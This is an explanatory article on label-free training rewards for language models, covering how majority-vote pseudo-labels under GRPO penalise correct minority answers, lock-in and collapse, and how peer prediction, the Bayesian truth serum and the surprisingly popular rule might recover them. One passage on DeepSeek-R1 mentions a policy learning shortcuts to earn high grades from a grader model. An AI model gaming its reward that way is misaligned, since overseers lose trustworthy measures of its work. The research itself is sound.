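# Label-free rewards that can recover correct minority answers: peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum as alternatives to majority vote

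## What is a label-free reward, and what is a correct minority answer?

A label-free reward is a score that developers can give to a language model's answer without knowing the right answer, so they can use it to train models on questions that have no answer key. In the best-known method, majority vote, the model answers the same question many times, and each attempt that matches the most frequent answer earns a point. This works when the most frequent answer is right. But if the model usually gives the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, the vote rewards the mistake and counts against the right answer.

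Economists and computer scientists faced a similar problem with surveys and product ratings, where nobody can check what people report. Paying people to agree gives them a reason to hide unusual opinions. Researchers designed other payment rules, called peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, and some of these can favour a minority answer.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a question and draws its response at random from that distribution, so asking it twice can produce two different answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as this distribution. A sample is one response drawn from the policy, and a group is all the samples for one question. Each sample gets a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more probable.

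If the developers know the correct answer, called the label or gold label, they can use a gold reward, which is 1 for a sample that matches the label and 0 for one that doesn't. The company DeepSeek used rewards of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A rule compared final answers to math problems with the known answers, test cases checked computer programs, and a second reward covered formatting. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

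Between the reward and the change in the model stands an algorithm. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question it draws a group of samples, scores them, and converts each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO then assigns each sample's advantage to every word fragment in that sample. The update makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely (*COPO*, 2025). GRPO also limits how far one update can move a probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither changes the sign of an advantage. DeepSeek used groups of 64 samples per question for *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for *DeepSeek-R1*.

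Only differences in reward within the group affect training. If every sample earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. So when every sample gives the same wrong answer, majority vote provides no training signal to correct it.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that after GRPO training, the majority answer over several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. The training seems to have made right answers more frequent on questions where the model could already find them. This was a single model with 7 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that their choice of questions and simple sampling method were partly responsible. Still, if training works mainly by reinforcing right answers that the model already gives sometimes, a reward that discourages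 those answers does real damage.

### Why labels may be missing

Labels cost money because people have to write or check them. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers also become harder to get as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. Some developers also want a model to learn from new questions as they arrive, before anybody has answered them. Labels can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of incorrect annotations in PRM800K, a carefully prepared set of marked solutions, at about 20%.

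Other tasks have no checker. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example. A second model can grade essays, but the longer the training runs, the more likely the policy is to find shortcuts that earn high grades. DeepSeek used human annotation for such tasks instead and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on them.

One response to the shortage is to buy a few labels and use them on well-chosen questions, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) does. The other is to use no labels at all. He et al. divide label-free rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the model's own outputs, and external ones, which come from elsewhere, such as the next words of an existing text. Intrinsic rewards measure either how confident the model is or how well its samples agree. Majority vote measures agreement, and it needs answers that a program can compare. It therefore suits questions that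 have a definite answer nobody has supplied, such as a number. A plain vote doesn't help with essays, because no two essays match.

### The majority-vote reward, worked through

The majority-vote reward gives 1 to every sample whose final answer is the most frequent one in the group, and 0 to the rest. The most frequent answer thus serves as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the missing label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on the benchmarks' own unlabelled questions, drawing 64 samples per question for the vote and keeping 32 of them for the update. *SpeCal* (2026) still describes majority voting as a representative way to build the pseudo-label.

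In an old puzzle, a patch of lilies doubles in size every day and covers a whole lake on day 48. On which day did it cover half the lake? The right answer is 47, and the tempting one is 24. A current model would answer correctly, but the puzzle makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that 6 of 10 sampled answers are 24 and the other 4 are 47.

Under the majority-vote reward, the six wrong samples get 1 and the four right ones get 0. The group's mean reward is 0.6, and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. Each wrong sample has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.82, and each right sample has an advantage of (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −1.22.

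| Answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | Advantage of each | Gold reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (wrong) | 6 | 1 | +0.82 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 47 (right) | 4 | 0 | −1.22 | 1 | +1.22 |

GRPO therefore makes 24 more likely and 47 less likely. Because there are only two answers, the majority-vote advantages are the gold advantages with their signs reversed.

The penalty for a right answer also grows as that answer gets rarer. If a share p of the group gives the winning answer, each winning sample has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each losing sample has −√(p/(1 − p)). If nine samples give the same wrong answer and one is right, the wrong samples get +0.33 each and the right one gets −3.

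An answer can also win without a majority. Suppose that out of ten samples, four answer 24, three give the correct answer, 47, and the other three each give a different wrong number. 24 wins, and the three correct samples get the same negative advantage as the last three, because the reward depends only on whether a sample matches the winning answer.

In both cases 47 is a correct minority answer, meaning a right answer that appears among the responses but is not the most frequent one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The right answer may be the policy's most likely answer overall, while a wrong answer happens to be the most frequent in a particular group of responses. Or the policy's most likely answer may be wrong.

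The difference matters because extra samples help only when the right answer lost by bad luck. Suppose the policy chooses between two answers and gives the right one 60% of the time. The right answer then loses the vote outright in about 17% of groups of 10, but in only about 4% of groups of 64. If the policy gives the right answer only 40% of the time, it loses in about 63% of groups of 10 and about 93% of groups of 64, so a bigger vote makes a wrong pseudo-label more likely. The hard cases for any replacement for majority vote are therefore those where the policy favors the wrong answer.

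Majority voting assumes that answers on which samples agree tend to be correct. This holds often enough that Zuo and colleagues reported large gains, but *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes label-free methods that settle on "spurious yet popular answers".

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Research on rewarding truthful answers began with human respondents. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, imagine a survey with the question "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?" A respondent's private signal is what she knows or believes about the question beforehand, which here is her own tax history. Her report is the answer she puts on the form. A payment rule is a formula that turns the reports into money or points.

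A surveyor can't look up each person's true answer. A flat fee gives respondents no reason to admit anything embarrassing, or to think before ticking a box. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same two problems in online ratings. Forming an opinion takes effort that mostly benefits others, and raters may hold back bad reviews out of kindness or fear of retaliation.

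Without a known correct answer, the payment rule can only compare reports with other reports. Each respondent's pay then depends on what the others report, so the respondents are playing a game (Lehmann, 2025, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*). An equilibrium of such a game is a set of strategies in which no respondent expects to gain by changing only her own. A payment rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium. Researchers usually require the strict version, in which a respondent expects to earn less by reporting dishonestly when the others report honestly. The weak version is not enough, because even a flat fee satisfies it by paying the same for any report.

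Paying for agreement, the human counterpart of the majority-vote reward, can fail the test. Miller and colleagues give an example with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out that the product is probably bad (about 79%). But even bad products please many people, so the probability that the next buyer has a good experience is still about 54%. If the rule pays her only when her report matches the next buyer's honest one, she is more likely to be paid if she writes "good". Other shoppers then don't learn about her bad experience, which they would want to know about.

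Lehmann describes a game in which two players earn points when their labels for a picture match. One player recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she doubts that the other will recognise the species. Her more exact answer was correct, but the scoring rule gave her a reason to withhold it. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a rule meant to remove this incentive to match others by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

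An honest answer need not be correct, though. In the tax survey, no single answer is correct for everybody, since one person may honestly say "yes" and another "no". The lily puzzle has one correct answer, but a respondent who mistakenly believes it is 24 is honest when she says so, and an incentive-compatible rule gives her an incentive to say it. Weaver and Prelec note that a low score under their rule does not show that a respondent lied, just as a wrong answer on a school exam does not show that the student meant to get it wrong.

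### Choosing an answer, eliciting reports and training a model

The literature often runs together three tasks in which majority vote plays a part.

Aggregation means choosing one answer from many. The ten lily answers already exist, nobody's pay depends on the choice, and an aggregation rule succeeds if it picks 47. Elicitation means paying people so that they report honestly. The payment rule is set before people report and influences what they say, and it succeeds if they reveal their private signals, including mistaken ones. Training means changing a model's behaviour with a reward. It succeeds if the model gives correct answers more often than before, measured against gold labels that the reward never used.

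To turn an aggregation rule into a training reward, we use the rule to pick an answer and give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it. Zuo and colleagues' definition allows majority voting "or another aggregation method". In principle, an elicitation rule is just as easy to convert. We treat each sample as a respondent and use its payment as its reward, which GRPO can handle because it accepts any number as a reward.

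It is much less clear whether the guarantees still hold after the conversion. Proofs of incentive compatibility assume respondents who hold private signals and choose their reports with the payment in mind. When ten answers are sampled from the same policy, it isn't obvious what would count as each one's private signal. The definition of equilibrium also considers one respondent changing her strategy while the others keep theirs, but a training update changes the policy that produces every sample in the next group. Because training repeats, an error in one reward shifts the answers used to compute the next, which can't happen in a one-off choice between ten fixed answers.

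The question is whether a payment rule designed to elicit honest reports can replace majority vote as a training reward. In the lily example, it would have to give the four samples with the answer 47 a positive advantage without access to the label. It would also have to keep rewarding the majority answer on the many questions where the majority is right. A rule that favoured answers just because they are rare would reward 47 here, but it would also reward errors on nearly every other question.

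## What does majority-vote training do to a correct minority answer?

Majority-vote training makes a model more likely to repeat its most frequent answer, so on any single question it tends to drive out a correct minority answer. Yet models trained this way often give more correct answers overall, including on questions where the majority used to be wrong. A replacement for majority vote has to keep those gains without suppressing correct minority answers.

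### The gains that a replacement has to match

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it is later tested on. It raised the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

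Training also improved the majority answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, maj@64, the share of questions on which the most frequent answer among 64 samples is correct, rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) treat this rise as a puzzle in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. If training only made each question's most frequent answer more frequent, maj@64 would hardly change, but the most frequent answer was correct on about 94 more of the 500 questions after training than before. Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on the same questions with gold labels, and majority-vote training came close to matching the result.

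They attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward, 0, to every wrong sample that doesn't match it. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote produced the right label for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those the correct labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that few matched the wrong label.

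A high share of the rewards can be correct even when every right answer is penalized. For example, if two of ten samples give the same wrong number, one gives the right number, and seven give different wrong numbers, majority vote rewards only the two matching samples. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, because the seven scattered errors get nothing, but the right sample also gets nothing. Under GRPO, the right sample then has an advantage of −0.5, the same as the scattered errors, while the two matching wrong samples have +2 each.

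The gains were also smaller on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 points on the hardest. Some of this improvement may have come from learning to stop and state an answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%), and during training its average response on the easiest level shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness.

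### One question under repeated votes

If a policy answers a question with two possible answers correctly 40% of the time, taking the majority over more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for this. Let B be 1 if the policy's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a group's majority differs from that more likely answer. Then:

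chance of a wrong pseudo-label = B + (1 − 2B) × V

The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is V when the policy favours the right answer and 1 − V when it favours the wrong one. V falls exponentially as the group grows, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels across many questions settles near the share of questions on which the policy favours a wrong answer. More sampling can't lower it further. You also can't tell from the votes alone which questions those are, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as a large majority for the right one.

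Each update also changes the odds of the next vote, so a few early losses can make a later win very unlikely. In groups of 15, a right answer with a probability of 40% wins the majority about 21% of the time. At 30% it wins 5% of the time, and at 20% it wins 0.4% of the time.

He et al. analyse an objective that adds up the majority-vote rewards and subtracts β times a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that maximises it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the wrong answer in the example starts at odds of 1.5 to 1, and each full round multiplies those odds by 2.72. The right answer's probability then falls from 40% to 20%, 8%, 3% and 1%. Each update in actual training moves the policy only part of that distance, but in the same direction. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability,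 the policy converges on whichever answer won at the start, which they call sharpening.

Once the probability of sampling the right answer falls to 1%, a group of 16 samples contains it less than a fifth of the time, so there would rarely be a correct sample for even a gold-label reward to reinforce.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, and on the other 3 its preferred answer changed between right and wrong. This experiment rewarded confident responses rather than majority answers, so it supports the general idea of sharpening more than the specific theorem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* used voting, with a training method that compares pairs of responses. In one run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2025,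 and nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong. The average share of samples that agreed with their group's majority rose to almost 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

### The extinction window

Most of those AIME questions were hopeless from the start. Questions on which the right answer could have won the vote are more worrying. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual questions through training and compared accuracy at the first three checkpoints with accuracy at the last five. They found that the model was reliably right on 44.5% of questions at the start and stayed that way, got clearly worse on 21.6%, and went from almost always wrong to mostly right on only 0.7%.

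That makes 31 damaged questions for every one learned, but the ratio depends heavily on the definitions. A question counts as "degraded" if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by more than 20 points. To count as "learned", it must start below 15% and finish at 50% or more. A question whose accuracy rises from 20% to 90% is therefore classed as "marginal stable" rather than "learned", even though training has recovered a correct minority answer.

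The share of MATH-500 questions that degraded also varied widely between models, at 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's measured accuracy on MATH-500, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues report that its degraded questions lost 63 points of accuracy on average, which would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and gains on the other questions couldn't plausibly have made up the difference. The two measurements may come from different stages of training, but either way the exact share deserves some caution.

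Lin and colleagues looked at the questions that ended up degraded or always wrong. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the right answer won about 58% of the votes on these questions early in training and almost none in the final third. Some decline is inevitable when questions are selected by how they ended, but the researchers also found that degraded questions rarely recovered. They call the early period, when the right answer can still win votes, the correct-answer extinction window.

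Developers can tell without labels that time to recover correct answers is running out by tracking the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. The flip rate drops as the model settles on its answers. In the Llama run, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it dropped. Lin and colleagues designed a fix for majority vote based on the flip rate.

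### How early luck decides the winner

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, tried to predict the winning answer before training. They had three small models answer ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a single letter. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the experiments they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached that point, and no other answer ever overtook the winner.

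To see why the start matters so much, suppose the wrong answer to the lily puzzle, 24, has a small lead over the correct answer, 47. Each group of samples is small, so its majority answer varies by chance. If 47 wins the first few votes, the updates make it more likely to win the next ones, and it may take the lead for good. Once either answer is well ahead, chance alone hardly ever reverses the order.

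Hwang and colleagues turned this into what they call a lock-in law. They measure the initial lead as the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In the simplest case each answer has its own separate score, and for small training steps:

chance that the runner-up wins ≈ chance that Z > gap / (σ × √η)

Here Z is a random number from the standard bell curve, η is the size of a training step, and σ measures the total noise from the votes during the race. If the answers are tied, each has a 50% chance of winning. A larger lead or smaller steps raise the leader's chance. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct.

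In real models, the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers a third answer's score also shifts the scores of the two leaders, possibly by different amounts. For instance, the answer 47 could lose because the same parameters support both it and an unpopular answer such as 46. When Hwang and colleagues left out this effect, they had to assume training steps 12 to 40 times larger than the actual ones to match the results.

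The researchers fixed their main predictions before any training began. They measured these links for every question and simulated 2,000 races per training run, holding the links at their starting values. The simulation had no constants fitted to the outcomes, yet it predicted them better than a statistical model the researchers had fitted to them. Its average squared error was lower by 0.057 to 0.084, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 0.25. A quicker formula did almost as well, but the researchers computed its predictions only after training. The simulation ranked questions better than it estimated exact probabilities, which were overconfident for some models and underconfident for another.

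In 113 of the 500 questions for the smallest Qwen model, the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was right, so training would favour the correct answer if the second overtook the first by chance. On other questions, the same kind of reversal would replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. A replacement reward has to act within the first few steps, before training settles on one answer. This evidence comes from single-letter answers without written reasoning, and long solutions may behave differently.

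Most of these runs trained on one question at a time. When 64 questions shared a run, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question had its own run. So the other questions in a run can change which answer wins.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Wilson and colleagues base the strongest defence of majority vote on this influence between questions. Each question in a batch produces a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how its rewards would change each parameter. A training step adds these gradients together and makes one change to the shared parameters. The researchers found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions account for the rest. A wrong pseudo-label therefore does little harm unless wrong labels on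 many questions push the parameters the same way.

Suppose training on each question pushes the model slightly in a useful direction shared by all questions, and more strongly in a direction specific to that question. Going from 100 questions to 400 makes the total useful push four times as large. The question-specific pushes only double in total, because they point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. With enough questions, the useful push dominates however many labels are wrong, provided the errors are unrelated.

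To test this, Wilson and colleagues recorded gradients for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the updates that majority vote and gold labels would each produce from the same set of responses. They then compared the two updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

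Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions. Their cosine was between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. They then corrected for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions:

corrected cosine = (vote with gold) / √((gold with gold) × (vote with vote))

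Each bracket is a cosine between updates from different halves. For all five models, the corrected value was between 0.997 and 1.013, with values above 1 explained by sampling error. On average, the wrong votes did not change the direction of the update.

The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions with a wrong majority. The majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them, at least for a small step. Nearly all of the improvement came from the other questions in the batch, which helped almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels.

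The researchers also deliberately corrupted the gold rewards in two ways. In one version, they flipped randomly chosen rewards between 0 and 1. In the other, they flipped about the same number by a shared rule, choosing the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
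| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shrink the update without changing its direction. If a fraction ε of the rewards flips, the average difference between right and wrong samples shrinks to (1 − 2ε) of its original size, so 30% flips leave 40% of the signal. Errors that follow the shared rule also push the update towards short responses on every question in the batch. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the gold direction. The majority-vote rewards on the same responses were wrong 7.5% of the time, and their errors were about as unrelated to one another as random errors.

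Training also helped on questions outside the training set. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 steps. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would change. He et al. saw something similar with their confidence reward. Training on single problems that the model usually got wrong still taught it to solve two other problems.

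Cancellation does not seem to protect every model through a whole training run. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, the same label a wrong majority would produce. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept improving with up to 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse results once half the labels were wrong.

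### How cancellation and lock-in can both be true

Wilson and colleagues' main result compares only two possible updates to the same model, but small differences can build up over many updates, and in their experiments they did. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised maj@64 on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while gold training had raised it to 84.5%. In an earlier comparison on the hardest problems, doubling the number of questions per batch did not close the gap.

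Repeating questions probably makes wrong labels more harmful. A question that keeps the same wrong label pushes the model in a similar direction on every pass, and those pushes are less likely to cancel out. Wilson and colleagues used at most 5,120 questions in 20 steps, from a pool of about 29,000, so few if any needed repeating. Zuo and colleagues went 80 times through the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Their batches were also small, with at most 30 different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the signal shared across questions starts to exceed the pushes specific to each question at about 37 to 50 questions. When Hwang and colleagues trained on a single question, no other questions could offset its push.

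Even with fresh questions, errors from different steps were slightly similar. Over nine consecutive steps, the cosine between the errors of two steps averaged 0.03, compared with about 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold updates. This similarity made the total error grow slightly faster than it would have by chance alone.

Wrong labels can also reinforce the same mistake across questions, as they would in a batch with many puzzles like the one about the lilies, where halving a number is tempting but wrong. Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail in subjects with widely shared misconceptions, but they did not train on one. Their cosines also exclude questions on which every sample was wrong, because gold rewards give no direction there. Majority vote can still reinforce a wrong answer on those questions, so the near-perfect match does not cover all of its effects.

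The effect of majority-vote training on a correct minority answer depends a lot on the other questions in the batch. If the set is large and varied, training on those questions may move the model towards the right answer even as the vote penalises it. They do much less to offset the penalty when the model trains repeatedly on a small set, or when many of the questions lead it to the same mistake.

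### When agreement collapses

A model can earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question, and once it does, majority voting can no longer correct it.

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority-vote reward. Its accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as the model converged on a single output. Only one of the models they tested with this reward improved, and it had received extra mathematical training before the experiment.

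He et al. found a slower decline in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority vote matched training on gold labels on three benchmarks, and sometimes did better. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty for drift and number of samples per question. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

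They also concluded that small datasets prevent collapse, because the changes to the model stay local, and that training on a few questions can be safe even when the model's initial answers are all wrong. But the AIME 2025 run had only 30 questions, and its agreement approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Evidently a small dataset doesn't always prevent collapse, though that run used a different model and training method, which may explain the conflict.

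According to He and colleagues, the timing of collapse depends mainly on how well the model's confidence matches correctness before training starts. They propose using the collapse step as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training with gold labels. Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that the starting model matters. Majority-vote training did not improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, but it worked on a version of the base model that they had first trained on about 52 billion word fragments of mathematical text and then on worked solutions.

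Other questions in the training set may also affect the timing. Hwang and colleagues cite Ding (2026), who showed that questions that share parameters can collapse together. Ding ranked runs by their risk of collapse, using measurements of the model taken before training.

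## How can predictions about other people's answers reveal a correct minority?

Collecting more votes doesn't help when most respondents favour the wrong answer, so finding the right one requires extra information, such as people's predictions of how others will answer. Under certain assumptions, the correct answer gets more votes than people predict, even when it loses the vote. The surprisingly popular algorithm compares actual with predicted votes to choose an answer, and the Bayesian truth serum uses the same comparison to reward people for honest reports.

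### Why votes and confidence are not enough

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, model such questions with biased coins and two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital, and each person's coin comes up "yes" 60% of the time. In the counterfactual world, Philadelphia is the capital, and the coin comes up "yes" 90% of the time. Everyone knows both percentages but not which world is actual. Each person sees only her own toss, which represents her private signal.

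"Yes" wins the vote in both worlds, so the majority answer doesn't show which one is real. The exact share of "yes" votes could, but a surveyor who sees 60% doesn't know what the share would have been in the other world. On a different question, "yes" might get 60% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

Asking people how confident they are does not solve the problem either. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with the same votes and the same confidences but opposite correct answers:

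| | Philadelphia | Columbia (South Carolina) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes-voters' confidence in "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| No-voters' confidence in "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes-voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no-voters predict | 71% | 25% |

These figures are invented and assume ideal respondents, who apply Bayes' rule without error. No method that uses only votes and confidences can get both questions right, because those inputs are the same for both. Prelec and colleagues prove a general version, which holds even with infinitely many respondents: for any set of votes and confidences, and any answer you choose, some pair of worlds would produce those numbers and make that answer correct.

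The questions do differ in the last two rows. On Philadelphia, both groups predict a higher share of yes votes than the actual 67%, and on Columbia, both predict a lower share.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A prediction report reveals something about the world that did not happen, because a respondent who is unsure which world is actual has to allow for both. Take the 60% and 90% coins again, and suppose that both worlds were equally likely beforehand. A person whose coin came up "yes" reasons as follows:

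chance that "yes" is correct = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

predicted share of yes votes = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

A person whose coin came up "no" gets:

chance that "yes" is correct = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

predicted share of yes votes = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

"Yes" gets 60% of the votes, less than either group predicted. On average, people predicted about 73% for "yes" and 27% for "no", but "no" gets 40%. So "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

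The rule doesn't favour "no" just because few people chose it. In the other possible world, 90% would have voted "yes", more than either group predicted, so the rule would have chosen the majority's answer. In this example, "yes" needs more than 75% of the votes to win, instead of 50%.

The rule can still fail by chance in a small group. With 10 respondents in the world where "no" is right, eight or more vote "yes" about 17% of the time, and the rule then picks the wrong answer. With 64 respondents, it picks the wrong answer about 1% of the time.

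Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule works for any question with two possible answers. If some people vote for the wrong answer, the average prediction for the correct answer is lower than its share of votes. The theorem assumes an infinite number of ideal respondents, who all know how likely each world was beforehand and how likely each signal is in each world. It also assumes that one person's signal doesn't affect another's within a given world, and that everyone votes by the same threshold, for example choosing whichever answer they think is more than 50% likely.

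The proof starts from the fact that people who vote for an answer consider it more likely than people who vote against it do. By Bayes' rule, the answer must then get a larger share of the votes when it is right than when it is wrong. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares. A correct answer's actual share is the larger one, so nobody predicts more than that, and anyone who has any doubt predicts less.

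Real people's predictions on the Philadelphia question fit the model. Those who voted "yes" thought almost everyone would agree with them, while those who voted "no" expected to be in the minority. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can see why others would say Philadelphia, but someone who has never heard of it has little reason to expect disagreement. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence would not have changed the result.

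*Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of Australia's capital, Canberra, which many people confuse with Sydney. It also gives the example of asking whether Alice Springs is the capital. Almost everyone would say no and expect others to say no, so "yes" would be rare but no more common than predicted. The rule therefore does not reward every rare answer.

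#### When respondents are less than ideal

People need not do the full calculation. Some may predict the share in the world they think more likely and ignore the other. In the coin example, yes-voters would then predict 90% and no-voters 60%, for an average of 78%, and "no" would still win.

Other people may find the prediction too hard and write 50%. This pulls the result towards the majority answer, and if everybody does it, the rule becomes majority vote. In the coin example, the result stays "no" until about 57% of respondents, spread evenly over both groups, write 50%.

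In theory, the method can recover even a correct answer that everyone thinks is probably wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people's signals favour option A 40% of the time if A is correct and 30% of the time if it isn't. The prior chance that A is correct is 40%, so even a person whose signal favours A thinks it only 47% likely. But if A is correct, it gets 40% of the reports against an average prediction of 34%, which makes it surprisingly popular.

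This works only if people report their signals rather than their conclusions. If everyone reported the option they thought more likely, they would all report B and predict that the others would too, so there would be no surprise to detect. The surprise can also be small. In the example it is 6 points, and with 100 respondents, a share of 40% typically varies by about 5 points through chance alone.

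Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents on two-answer questions, drawing the coins and prior probabilities at random. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large samples. Majorities of 90% were right about nine times in ten, but majorities of 55% did hardly better than chance. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that under different ones, majority vote does better on average than the surprisingly popular rule.

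#### More than two answers

With three or more answers, several can beat their predictions at once. Prelec and colleagues therefore give each answer k a score:

score of k = actual share of k × sum over all answers i of (k-voters' prediction for i / i-voters' prediction for k)

For ideal respondents, the sum equals 1 divided by the share people would have expected for k before seeing their own signals, so the score is the actual share divided by the expected share. In the coin example, the expected share of "no" was 25%, halfway between 10% and 40%. "No" therefore scores 40/25 = 1.6, and "yes" scores 60/75 = 0.8.

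The two scores differ by a factor of two because no-voters gave the correct answer an 80% chance and yes-voters gave it 40%. In general, an answer's score is proportional to the probability that its supporters assign to the correct answer. The surveyor can therefore identify the best-informed group by its score, without knowing which answer is correct.

The method finds the right answer only if the people who vote for an answer give it more probability than anyone else does. Prelec and colleagues show how it fails otherwise. Suppose A is correct, and its supporters give it a 40% chance, with 30% each for B and C. B's supporters give A 45% and B 55%. The method chooses B because B's supporters give A more probability than A's own supporters do.

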